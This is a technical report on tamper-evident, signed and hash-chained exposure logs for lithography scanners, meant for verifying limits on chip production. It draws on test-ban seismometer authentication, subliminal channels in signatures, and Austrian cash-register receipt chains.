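# Hash-chained, signed and time-stamped exposure logs for lithography scanners

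## What a lithography scanner records and who might alter it

A lithography scanner is the machine in a chip plant that uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It also stores data on what it printed. These data form an exposure log, and each entry is an exposure record. If states agreed to limit the production of advanced chips, inspectors could use such logs to estimate how much a plant had made, which would give the plant's owner reasons to delete, reorder or reuse records. Engineers in other fields have faced the same problem and use hash chains, digital signatures, time stamps and unpredictable challenges to reveal changes to a log. None of these methods can prove that the machine never ran while the log was off.

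A dispute in June 2026 over extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners showed how little an outsider can currently check. These are the most advanced lithography scanners, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It may not sell them to China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed one could be operating there. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any part specially designed for one. After a meeting in April, it also circulated a document among officials in Washington. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), citing Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, reports that it listed 314 EUV machines in use worldwide, 26 decommissioned and none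 in China. ASML added that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help.

The officials, who spoke anonymously, offered no proof either. They accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment to China, which the company denies, but declined to show documents. Part of ASML's case doesn't depend on data, since a machine that weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing is hard to smuggle and harder to run in secret. The claim about connectivity is weaker evidence, because ASML builds the machines, receives their data and decides what counts as abnormal, and officials in Washington have to take its word for the telemetry. The 26 decommissioned machines presumably send no data at all, so ASML could not use a lost connection as a warning sign for them. ASML's count may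 well be right, but nobody outside the company can confirm it from the data.

### What the machine does and what it writes down

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern plants, with a light-sensitive coating. The pattern for one layer of the chip is on a plate called a reticle. The scanner shines light through the reticle (or, in EUV machines, reflects light off it) and projects a reduced image onto a small rectangle of the wafer called a field. It then moves the wafer and prints the next field, covering the wafer in roughly a hundred fields. Dose is the light energy that reaches each unit of area, and too little or too much spoils the pattern. Wafers move through the plant in batches called lots, typically of 25.

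Older scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 nanometres for EUV. The best of them, immersion scanners, hold a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail. *The Lithography Loophole* (Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, American Enterprise Institute, April 2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers use immersion scanners to make chips that would otherwise call for EUV, printing the finest layers in two, three or four passes instead of the one an EUV scanner would need. SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre-generation chips in 2022 without any EUV scanners.

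To estimate chip output from exposures, an inspector needs to know which reticle the scanner used each time, as well as the total number of exposures. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, with the dozen or so most critical layers exposed two or four times on immersion tools. A log of 8,000 wafer exposures might therefore represent 100 finished wafers, or a much larger number of simpler ones. Fedasiuk and Torres also want export rules to depend on what a tool can do rather than what its buyer declares, and they cite a scanner designed for 28-nanometre chips that SMIC has been testing for 7-nanometre ones. A tool's capability sets an upper limit on production, but an inspector needs the exposure records to judge how close a plant came to that limit.

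The format of those records is only partly public. Chip plants collect data from their tools through SECS/GEM, a set of standards from the industry association SEMI. These standards specify how a tool and the plant's computers exchange messages, but leave much of the content to the tool's maker. The log formats of ASML's scanners are proprietary. The logs very likely identify the lot, wafer, reticle, dose and time, since process engineers need all of these to trace a defect to its cause, but the drafters of a treaty would need to confirm this first.

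More is known about how the data leave the plant. *Equipment and Fab Integration Solutions* (Reback and Gerhardt, 2025), a set of slides for a December 2025 conference, describes the remote link that ASML has used since 2005 and that supports all its tools. Gerhardt is a system engineer at ASML. ASML's service staff use the link to download files, either on request or on a schedule, and to monitor performance around the clock. They can also view a machine's screen, take control of it once an operator at the plant approves, and send it authorised commands. The volume of machine data has tripled in ten years.

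The slides list data integrity, authenticity, encryption and access control among the link's key requirements. These protect the traffic between the plant and ASML from third parties. They do not protect against a plant that falsifies a file before it enters the link, because the false file would still arrive encrypted and intact. The plant's owner can also unplug the connection at the plant. ASML would notice the lost connection and would then have to work out whether the cause was a network fault, a repair or an attempt at concealment.

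### What inspectors have asked for, and what Congress may take away

Published proposals for verifying agreements on AI extend to chip plants, but in little detail. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls for monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) includes inspections of semiconductor plants among ten methods. Neither paper specifies a scanner log, the events it should cover, who should sign it, or how an inspector would know that it was complete. Legislators have concentrated on finished chips. The Chip Security Act, now before the US Congress, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

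A second bill, the MATCH Act, covers the scanners themselves and could narrow the one data channel that exists. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026 to align allied export controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The original version would have banned selling or servicing immersion scanners anywhere in a "country of concern", according to its sponsors' summary, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

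The servicing clause has since become milder. The 27 March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) directed US agencies to press allies for licence rules on servicing at listed Chinese plants, under a policy of denial. The 20 April substitute text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) kept a presumption of denial for exports to those plants but called only for a licensing requirement on servicing. An amendment filed in June with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) repeated that wording. Faisal reports that under the version now heading for a vote, ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban.

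On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal says Scott's approval was the last the plan needed, but Congress has yet to pass the package. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 per cent.

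Allies would have 150 days to match the American rules, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry calls such extraterritorial measures unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Unlike the United States, the Netherlands still allows servicing and repair in China, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (Bits&Chips).

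Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that without limits on servicing, China could keep its several hundred DUV machines running indefinitely. But ASML runs the remote link for its service operations, so if it lost permission to service a machine, it would probably lose the data too, although that depends on how regulators define servicing. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has also warned that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, and there would be no reason for Chinese-built scanners to send data to the Netherlands. A log meant for inspectors would have to work without the vendor's service contract and be credible to people who trust neither the vendor nor the plant.

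### Hashes, signatures and keys

Three pieces of cryptography recur in every system that tries to do this.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, or work back from a hash to its input unless they can guess the input. The widely used SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Changing one letter gives an unrelated hash, so an inspector who has kept the hash of a file can tell later whether the file has changed.

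A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. For example, a scanner could hold the private key in a sealed component while inspectors in ten countries carry copies of the public key. Nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of the private key computes from a message and that anyone with the public key can check. For example, if the scanner signs "wafer 504, 100 fields" and somebody changes 100 to 90, the check fails. In symbols, with *H* for the hash function and *r* for a record, the signer computes

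*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*r*))

and the inspector computes Verify(public key, *H*(*r*), *s*), which gives yes or no. The inspector's copy of the key can check signatures and cannot make them. That protects the plant as well, since an inspector who wanted to invent a violation could not produce a signed record of it.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly these data, but not that the data are true. If a plant relabels a reticle so that the scanner reads the wrong identity, the scanner will sign that wrong identity.

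### The example scanner and the host's possible moves

This report compares methods by applying them all to the same hypothetical scanner, which has round numbers for simplicity. It exposes 120 wafers an hour, with 100 fields on each, and writes one exposure record per wafer, or one every 30 seconds and 2,880 a day. Real immersion scanners are faster. The ASML series that Fedasiuk and Torres describe handles 275 to 330 wafers an hour, which would produce 6,600 to 7,920 records a day at one record per wafer. Each of the example scanner's records also includes a cumulative exposure count, the total number of fields exposed since the log began, so record *n* shows a count of 100*n*. A sealed component, the signing unit, holds the private key and signs each record.

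If the log starts at midnight, records 501 to 505 fall shortly after four in the morning:

| Record | Finished at | Lot and wafer | Reticle | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Fields | Cumulative exposure count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 04:10:30 | A, 23 | R-04 | 30 | 100 | 50,100 |
| 502 | 04:11:00 | A, 24 | R-04 | 30 | 100 | 50,200 |
| 503 | 04:11:30 | A, 25 | R-04 | 30 | 100 | 50,300 |
| 504 | 04:12:00 | B, 1 | R-17 | 30 | 100 | 50,400 |
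| 505 | 04:12:30 | B, 2 | R-17 | 30 | 100 | 50,500 |

Suppose that reticle R-17 prints a layer of a chip that an agreement limits, and reticle R-04 prints a layer of a chip that it does not limit. The scanner is on the premises of the host, the state or company that runs it. The host controls the building, the power, the network and the staff, and months pass between inspections. The host has seven basic ways to falsify the record.

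| Move | What the host does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Alter | Changes the reticle in record 504 from R-17 to R-04 | A limited wafer passes for an ordinary one |
| Delete | Removes record 504 and keeps 505 | One limited wafer disappears |
| Reorder | Puts record 504 ahead of 503 | The wafer seems to predate a limit that took effect between the two |
| Truncate | Hands over the log up to 503 and calls it complete | Everything recent disappears |
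| Replay | Presents 501 to 503 again as the next three wafers | Old, innocent work covers for new work |
| Forge | Writes its own records 504 and 505, both with R-04 | The log shows whatever the host likes |
| Run unlogged | Exposes a wafer with R-17 between 503 and 504 and creates no record | The log stays intact and the wafer never enters it |

The first six attacks take only a few minutes with a text editor if the log is an ordinary unsigned file. The host can delete record 504, renumber the later records and correct the running totals, and nothing will look wrong. Signatures make this much harder because an altered record fails the check and forging one requires the private key. The security of the whole log therefore depends on the signing unit that holds the key. Deleting a record from the middle is also detectable. Without record 504, the record numbers jump from 503 to 505 and the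 count jumps from 50,300 to 50,500. The host cannot correct either figure because the signature on record 505 covers both. The same figures also expose reordering. Hash chains, which Austria requires in its cash registers, link the records even more tightly.

These measures do not detect truncation. A log that ends at record 503, with a count of 50,300 and every signature valid, is identical to the log of a scanner that stopped at 04:11:30. Replay can also go undetected. Signatures on old records remain valid for ever, so an inspector can recognise the records as old only by knowing which record numbers have already appeared or by demanding fresh data.

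Like the host, the vendor has access to the scanner. Reback and Gerhardt's slides list software patches and upgrades among the uses of equipment data, and whoever writes a scanner's software can change what it reports. In the June dispute, Washington suspected the vendor. If ASML built the signing unit and could reprogram it remotely, an American or Chinese inspector would still depend on ASML's honesty, roughly as Lutnick did.

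Running the scanner unlogged differs from tampering with the log because it alters no record. The signing unit signs entry 503 and then 504, the counts agree, and the extra wafer leaves no gap because the unit received no data about it. Lorry tachographs have had the same problem for decades.

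## Test-ban seismometers: signing data on another state's territory

In the early 1970s, American engineers faced much the same problem as a scanner's inspector. The United States wanted to check a proposed ban on all nuclear tests by placing seismometers, which record ground motion, in boreholes in the Soviet Union. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, needed a way for the United States to trust readings that the Soviets had handled. *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, by Gustavus Simmons, describes how he and his colleagues at Sandia approached the problem.

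The usual military method was to encrypt the whole message. Moscow could not accept this because an American box that sent unreadable messages out of the country might be sending anything. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a Soviet view that checking military activities without disarmament amounted to espionage. The Soviets therefore had to be able to read every message but unable to forge one that the Americans would believe. Simmons calls this authentication without secrecy, and thinks the seismic stations were the first application to require it.

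### From a shared key to a key pair

In 1972 Sandia had only shared-key cryptography, in which sender and receiver hold the same secret key and anyone who has it can both make and check a message. Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, designed a station that would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short tag. The station would compute the tag by running the whole message through a cipher block by block, so that a change anywhere in the readings would change the tag. Cryptographers now call such a tag a message authentication code.

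If the example scanner worked this way, the host could read record 504 as it left the building, but could not compute a valid tag for a version that named reticle R-04. The host also could not tell whether the tag's random-looking bits were an honest tag or might be a short encrypted message about the plant. It could find out only by recomputing the tag with the key, and the inspector could not release the key until the record had arrived, because the host could forge records with it. Until then, the host had to trust the inspector. Simmons explains that a new key for each block of data, released as soon as the block arrived, would cut the wait to roughly the delay of a two-way satellite link, though it could not eliminate the wait.

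Key pairs, which entered the open literature a few years later, removed the wait. In the new design, the package in the borehole held a private key and would erase it if anyone tampered with the package. The Soviets would have the public key from the start, since it could be used to check messages but not to forge them. They could check each message before it left, delaying it in a buffer if necessary. Each message would also include the station's identity, the date, the time and a message number.

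The Americans still knew the private key, however, and could have used it to fake a Soviet explosion. The Soviets could therefore have dismissed a genuine recording as a forgery, and the Americans would have had no way to convince the United Nations otherwise. Simmons proposed that the host, the inspector and an outside arbiter each supply a signing device with its own private key, and that the data pass through all three devices, so that a forger would need every key. Sandia also considered a single key made from three secret parts, but dropped the idea because of practical difficulties over trust in the equipment.

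### Messages hidden in signatures

Even with the public key, the host could miss a hidden message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) begins with an example that hides one bit. Suppose each message has two valid ciphertexts, and the public key decrypts both to the same message. The signing unit sends the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1. The host decrypts the ciphertext, reads "wafer 504, 100 fields" and correctly concludes that the message contains nothing else. The inspector knows both secret encryption keys, so he encrypts the message each way and sees which version the unit sent. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In the example scanner it would carry 2,880 bits a day, or 360 bytes.

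Many signature schemes allow far more than two valid signatures per message. One of Simmons's examples is ElGamal's scheme, in which the signer chooses a new secret number *r* for every signature. The public values are a prime *p*, a base *ω* and *k* = *ω*^*u* mod *p*, where *u* is the private key. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *x* = *ω*^*r* mod *p* and then finds the *y* that satisfies

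*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check it by confirming that *ω*^*m* and *k*^*x* · *x*^*y* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. But someone who knows *u* can solve the same equation for *r*, so a rigged signing unit can send that person a secret message by using it as the "random" number *r*.

In a toy example, *p* = 23, *ω* = 5 and *u* = 7, which makes *k* = 17. To sign the message 5 while hiding the number 3, the unit sets *r* = 3 and produces the signature (10, 15). To hide 21 instead, it produces (14, 5). Both signatures pass the host's check, with a remainder of 20 on each side. The inspector recovers the 3 from the first signature by calculating (5 − 7 × 10) ÷ 15 in arithmetic modulo 22.

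The test-ban network signs its data with ECDSA, a later scheme that also uses a secret number for each signature. In ECDSA's common 256-bit form, that number could hide about 32 bytes of other data. The example scanner's 2,880 daily signatures could carry 92 kilobytes, enough for some 15,000 words of English. A chip plant would worry about leaks of its process settings, defect rates and customers' orders.

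The simplest defence is to limit the data the signing unit receives. If it receives only the agreed fields of each record, through a one-way connection, it can leak only what the inspector will get anyway. This works less well if the inspector wants the unit to check those fields against the scanner's raw sensor signals, since the unit would then receive much more information about the process. It also fails if the plant agreed to send out only totals and keep the records on site.

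Deterministic signatures are a more common suggestion. The unit calculates its secret number from the private key and the record by a fixed rule, which leaves it no choice to exploit, but the host cannot check that the unit followed the rule without knowing the private key. Asking the unit to sign the same record twice would catch a careless design, but a dishonest unit could remember its first answer and repeat it. It is better to use a scheme in which each record has only one valid signature under a given public key, as in some forms of RSA. The host's ordinary signature check then also confirms that the unit had no choice, provided that someone has checked that the key is properly formed.

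With ElGamal's scheme, the host could also help choose the secret number. The unit picks a number *a* and sends the host *ω*^*a* mod *p*. The host replies with a random *b*, and the unit must sign with *r* = *a* + *b*. The host can check that the resulting *x* equals *ω*^*a* · *ω*^*b* mod *p*, but it never learns *a* and so cannot work out the private key. The unit cannot control *x* either, since it committed to *a* before receiving *b*. It could still leave some signatures unfinished and leak a little information through the pattern of failures, though the host would see those failures. Simmons's chain of three signing devices lacks this protection, because anyone can undo the outer layers with the public keys and recover the inspector's signature, along with anything hidden in it.

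No signature scheme can prevent messages from being hidden in the record itself. The last digit of a dose reading, or a half-second delay in sending a record, could also carry a hidden bit. To prevent this, the host would have to insist on rounded values and release records at fixed times.

### The network that exists now

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not yet in force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its International Monitoring System operates anyway. The CTBTO, which runs the network, reports 293 certified stations out of a planned 321 in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some stations monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, while others sample the air for radioactive material. All send their data to a centre in Vienna.

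A Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended key pairs for a treaty with many members. With a shared key, any state that could check the data could also forge them. The test ban treaty now has 187 signatories. By 1999, when *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* was published, a station had to authenticate its data to be certified.

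Each station keeps its private key in tamper-resistant hardware that reports attempts to interfere with it, as Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues explain in *CTBTO* (2012). According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), the hardware generates the key pair itself, so nobody has to carry a private key to the site, as the Americans would have done in the borehole design. The equipment is in a locked vault or cabinet with a switch that detects opening, and seismic stations send the switch's state with their readings. If a signature fails, Vienna does not use the data to detect explosions. The station also checks the signature on any command from Vienna, such as an order to calibrate a sensor or change a key. A scanner's signing unit would need to check commands in a similar way, especially if the vendor had remote access.

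Stations that transmit continuously divide their readings into frames, usually covering ten seconds or less. A simple seismic station has three channels, one for each direction of ground motion. It signs each channel separately and then signs the whole frame. An exposure record could use the same structure, with one signature on the reticle and field count and another on the dose. The host could then show an inspector the reticle and field count while keeping the dose secret, and the inspector could still check the signature on what he received.

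Frames in the current format also have sequence numbers. The station and data centre exchange acknowledgements, called Acknack frames, to establish which numbers have arrived and which are missing. The station can then resend the missing frames from storage, which must hold at least seven days of data. For the example scanner, that would be 20,160 records. If the inspector received records 503 and 505 but not 504, his computer would request 504, and the signing unit could resend it with its original signature. Unlike these frames, each signed record in Austria's cash registers depends on the one before.

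### How complete the data have to be

Coyne and colleagues report that continuous stations must deliver at least 98 per cent of the expected data to Vienna, and that 97 per cent should arrive within five minutes of recording. The 98 per cent minimum still applied in June 2023, according to *Statistics and Failure Analysis of International Monitoring System Seismic, Hydroacoustic and Infrasound Stations* (2023). The evidence for the five-minute rule dates from 2012, so the rule may have changed since then.

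Many stations have fallen short of the required availability. *Operation of International Monitoring System Network* (Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues, 2015) reports average availability in 2014 of 95.70 per cent for the primary seismic stations, 97.68 per cent for the infrasound stations and 88.78 per cent for the underwater ones. Slides from CTBTO (2017) give 96 per cent as the threshold for commissioning the network and call full compliance at every station "a real challenge". In 2025 the communication links were available 96.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 99.5 per cent. CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites, without which the links would have been available 99.6 per cent of the time. The 2025 figures do not show how much usable data the stations produced.

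A 98 per cent rule would be far too loose for a scanner. It would let the example scanner lose about 58 records a day, or 21,000 a year. At 80 exposures per finished wafer, roughly the number for a 7-nanometre chip, that is more than 260 finished wafers, and the host could choose which records to lose. Seismologists can tolerate gaps because a large explosion shakes the ground at many stations, so if a state cut off its own stations, those in neighbouring states could still detect the explosion. No other scanner can detect an exposure made on this one. An agreement could therefore allow late records but should require all of them eventually. Storing them would be easy, since a year's records at 500 bytes each would take up about half a gigabyte.

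### Newest data first

When a connection returns after a long outage, a station in the test-ban network sends its newest data first and works backwards through the backlog. If it sent the oldest first, current readings would be delayed behind hours of old ones and would also miss the five-minute limit.

If the example scanner's link fails just after 04:10 and comes back at 04:12:30 with records 501 to 504 waiting, the inspector receives 505 first, then 504, 503, 502 and 501. On a slow link, new records would arrive between these older ones. The inspector therefore can't rely on the order of arrival to determine the order of exposure, and has to sort the records by their signed numbers and times.

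This matters for detecting replay. The inspector's computer should keep a list of missing numbers and accept each of them once, so that a second copy of 503 would show up as a duplicate. A simpler rule, rejecting any record numbered lower than the latest one received, would throw away four genuine records here.

Sending the newest record first also helps the inspector. As soon as record 505 arrives, he can work out from its cumulative exposure count of 50,500 how many fields the missing records should cover, though not which reticles the scanner used. A host that invented the outage could withhold those records but not edit them. While the link works and the five-minute rule holds, the host could hide at most the last ten or so records by truncation, because the inspector would already have copies of the rest. But many plants may refuse a permanent connection, and an inspector who visits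 every few months doesn't get this protection.

### A sensor that nobody doubts

Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) announced a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work. It assumes that a suitable system for acquiring the data already exists, and that a cheat can only manipulate the data themselves, by forging, modifying or resending them. This was fairly reasonable for a seismometer, because the Americans would have built the package and sealed it in a borehole, where the ground would have moved it regardless of what the Soviets wanted.

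Nikolova and colleagues report that since 2013 the network has not counted a seismic or acoustic station's data as available if the sensor supplies no input or the signal never changes. Without this rule, a disconnected seismometer could count as available while sending a complete, correctly signed stream of zeros. The data centre in Vienna also compares each station's signals with those from the rest of the network.

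Both checks are harder to apply to a scanner. The ground is never perfectly still, so a flat line from a seismometer means something is wrong. A scanner may stand idle for hours because of a repair or a shortage of orders, and even an honest host's log would then be empty. The signing unit could send a signed "no exposures" message every minute, which would at least show that the unit was running. But the unit would still depend on the scanner, which the host runs, to report each exposure.

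Simmons's assumption therefore fits a scanner only if the inspector can trust the path from the exposure hardware to the signing unit. The inspector might install a separate sensor to count flashes of light or movements of the wafer stage, which would make the arrangement more like the seismometer in its borehole. The host would then have an unfamiliar device inside one of its most valuable machines, and that device could collect much more information about the host's process and leak more through its signatures.

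## Austrian cash registers: chaining signed records

Shops and restaurants can evade tax by deleting cash sales from their registers. To make this harder, Austria requires registers to sign each sale and link it to the one before. The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Cash Register Security Regulation* (2015) sets out the rules, and the signing device became compulsory on 1 April 2017, according to the ministry's *Security Device in Cash Registers*. The ministry's *Erlass zur Einzelaufzeichnungs-, Registrierkassen- und Belegerteilungspflicht* (2019), a decree that interprets the law for tax offices, applies the requirement to businesses that turn over more than 15,000 euros a year, including more than 7,500 euros in cash.

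A shopkeeper is in much the same position as a scanner's host. He owns the register, keeps its log and benefits if records disappear. Unlike the seismic stations that report to Vienna, the registers do not send records of individual sales to the authorities, so officials see a log only when they ask for it.

### What a register signs

The register prints a code, usually a QR code, on each receipt. The code contains seven fields and a signature that covers them all. efsta's *Fiscal Requirements*, a guide to one company's register software, includes a sample code for a sale of 12.35 euros. The last column of this table shows what record 504 of the example scanner could contain instead.

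| Field | Sample receipt | Exposure record |
|---|---|---|
| Register number | 01/1 | The scanner's serial number |
| Serial number | 2264 | 504 |
| Date and time | 1 March 2016, 17:36:27 | The date, 04:12:00 |
| Amounts at five tax rates | 3.49, 6.63, 2.23, 0.00, 0.00 | Lot B, wafer 1, reticle R-17, 30 mJ/cm², 100 fields |
| Encrypted running turnover | V8WmZ6Bt | Cumulative exposure count of 50,400 |
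| Certificate number | A 30-digit number | The number of the signing unit's public key |
| Link to the previous receipt | btEC7xqxak0= | The hash of record 503 |

The register number distinguishes registers that share a signing unit, and the certificate number identifies the public key for checking the signature. The time comes from the register's own clock, which may be wrong. The regulation's technical annex, *Detailed Specifications*, prescribes Austrian local time with no time zone. If a register follows summer time, the hour from 2 to 3 a.m. occurs twice one night each autumn. This hardly matters in a shop, but the example scanner would produce two sets of 120 records with identical times, so an exposure log should use universal time.

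The running turnover is the sum of all sales since the register started. It is encrypted because a competitor could otherwise buy a coffee on Monday and another on Friday, then subtract the first total from the second to learn the café's takings for the week. The register hashes its own number together with the receipt's serial number, uses the result with AES-256, a standard cipher, to generate a stream of unpredictable bits, and combines those bits with the total. Each new serial number gives a new stream, since two totals encrypted with the same stream would reveal how they differ. The owner gives the tax authority the key when registering the machine. If outsiders carried or stored a chip plant's records, the plant might want to encrypt its cumulative exposure count in the same way and give the inspector the key.

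### The hash chain

The link in the last field turns a pile of signed receipts into a hash chain. In general form, with *H* for the hash function,

*h*(*n*) = *H*(record *n*, *h*(*n* − 1))

Each hash therefore depends on the record itself and on the hash before it, which depends on the one before that. Written out for three records of the example scanner,

*h*(503) = *H*(record 503, *H*(record 502, *H*(record 501, *h*(500))))

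If the host changes a dose in record 501, *h*(501) changes, and so do *h*(502) and *h*(503). The latest hash, called the log head, fixes the content and order of everything before it. The signing unit signs each record together with the previous hash, so nobody without the private key can make an altered chain valid again.

In a slight variation on the formula, the Austrian register hashes the whole previous receipt, including that receipt's own link and signature, with SHA-256 and keeps the first eight of the hash's 32 bytes. A draft amendment to the annex, shown in the Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Textgegenüberstellung* (2026), relabels one tax-rate field but does not change this rule.

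The first receipt has no predecessor, so the register hashes its own number instead. This start receipt is for zero euros, with a running turnover of zero. The owner has a week after registration to submit it to a ministry app or web service. Either one checks the signature against the registered certificate and confirms that the turnover decrypts to zero. For a scanner, an inspector could watch the signing unit create record 0 and note the public key and the zero count. Otherwise the host could run the machine for a month, discard that log and present a second one as the first.

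If a register breaks down and needs a new log, the regulation requires the owner to link the new log to either the last available receipt of the old one or its start receipt. A scanner's new log must link to the last available record, because if it linked to record 0, the host could drop every later record in the old log.

### Deleting, swapping and copying records

Suppose the host can edit the stored log but cannot sign anything. The inspector checks that each record contains the hash of the record before it, that its number is one higher, and that its cumulative exposure count equals the previous count plus its own fields. The table shows what he finds after three different changes.

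| Change | Resulting order | Previous hash | Record number | Cumulative exposure count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 503 | 501, 502, 504 | 504 contains *h*(503) but follows 502 | Jumps from 502 to 504 | Rises by 200 for a wafer with 100 fields |
| Swap 502 and 503 | 501, 503, 502, 504 | Wrong in 503, 502 and 504 | Jumps to 503, falls to 502, jumps to 504 | Goes from 50,100 to 50,300, 50,200 and 50,400 |
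| Copy 501 and insert it after 503 | 501, 502, 503, 501, 504 | The copy contains *h*(500) but follows 503, and 504 contains *h*(503) but follows the copy | Falls to 501, then jumps to 504 | Falls to 50,100, then rises by 300 for 100 fields |

Every signature in these three logs is valid, since the host has only moved, removed or copied genuine records. All three checks fail in each log, but the hash check is still needed because the other two cover only the number and the count. Suppose a faulty signing unit has signed two records numbered 503, both with a count of 50,300 but with different reticles. The host could substitute one for the other without changing the number or the count, but record 504 contains the hash of only one of them.

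The count is most useful if it comes from a counter in the exposure hardware instead of the logging software. If the software then missed a wafer between records 503 and 504, the record numbers would still be consecutive and the hashes would still match, but the count would rise by 200.

ZTP.at publishes an open-source program that makes similar checks on Austrian logs. It verifies the signatures and links, looks for repeated serial numbers and, if the user supplies the AES key, recalculates the running turnover. It stores every serial number it reads, so its memory use grows with the log. An inspector's program could avoid this by requiring consecutive numbers and storing only the latest.

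### A host that can sign

A host that controls the signing key can defeat all three checks. It deletes record 503, renumbers 504 as 503, lowers that record's count to 50,300, sets its previous hash to *h*(502) and signs the result. It then makes the corresponding changes to each later record and signs it again. At the end of the first day, rewriting the 2,377 affected records would take about four minutes at ten signatures a second. The new log ends at record 2,879 with a count of 287,900 and an unbroken chain.

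An Austrian shopkeeper may be able to forge records without stealing the signing key. The ministry's decree requires the signing unit to be a chip card or similar sealed hardware from which nobody can extract the key. But the unit signs data that the register prepares, including the serial number, the turnover and the link. Somebody who altered the register's software could therefore get the unit to sign a day's rewritten receipts one by one. Businesses with more than 30 registers are allowed to use approved software instead of a sealed unit.

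The regulation also lets testers of signing units skip signature law's requirement of sole control of the unit, "due to the chaining". That requirement protects a key's owner against others who might sign in his name. Both the requirement and the chain alone would do little to restrain a dishonest owner. A scanner's signing unit should keep the record number, the exposure count and the last hash inside its sealed hardware, and refuse to sign a second record with the same number.

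Even a host that can sign cannot change copies that other people already have. Austrian law obliges customers to take their receipts with them, and the link on each receipt depends on every earlier sale. A shopkeeper who deletes a sale from the log and re-signs the later ones risks being caught if an official sees one of the later customers' receipts. Most customers presumably throw theirs away, but he can't know which ones survive. Chip plants don't give outsiders a receipt for each wafer, so the inspector has to collect his own copies.

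### Receipts for zero euros

During a check, an Austrian official can require the shopkeeper to enter a sale of zero euros on the spot and hand over the signed receipt. According to the decree, the tax authority keeps these receipts so that auditors can later compare them with the log. The authority can then require the shopkeeper to hand over the log itself, normally within two working days.

An inspector who arrives at the example scanner at two in the afternoon on the first day finds 1,680 records. He asks the signing unit for a zero record, an entry that exposes nothing, and takes a copy away. It has number 1,681, a count of 168,000 and the hash of record 1,680. If the host later deletes record 503 and re-signs the rest, the zero record must become number 1,680, with a count of 167,900 and a different previous hash. All three values will then differ from those in the inspector's copy,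 which is only a few hundred bytes long. ZTP.at's program supports the same kind of comparison, since it can start checking from any receipt the user has saved.

The zero record has a number but no fields, so the count in later records is no longer exactly 100 times the record number. The inspector's rule for the count still works, because it adds only the fields in each record. He can also compare the counts from two visits to find the total for the period between them. If the scanner runs nonstop for 90 days, the count should rise by 25.92 million.

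A zero record protects only the records before it, and only from later changes. The host could have rewritten all of that morning's records just before the inspector arrived, because nobody outside had a copy yet. It could also delete records made after the visit from the end of the log, a problem that designers of computer audit logs have worked on. A zero record proves that the signing unit made it after the inspector asked only if it includes an unpredictable number the inspector chose, as in some safeguards cameras.

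At the end of each month, the register also signs a zero receipt containing the current running turnover. December's also serves as the yearly receipt, which the owner must print, keep and have checked through the ministry's app or web service by 15 February. This check gives the authorities a record to compare with the log later. The other monthly receipts stay with the shopkeeper, who could re-sign them along with the rest of the log, so a scanner's monthly records should go to the inspector straight away.

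The decree exempts registers from monthly receipts while they are not in use. A treaty should not copy this exemption, because missing receipts could also mean that the host had disconnected the signing unit.

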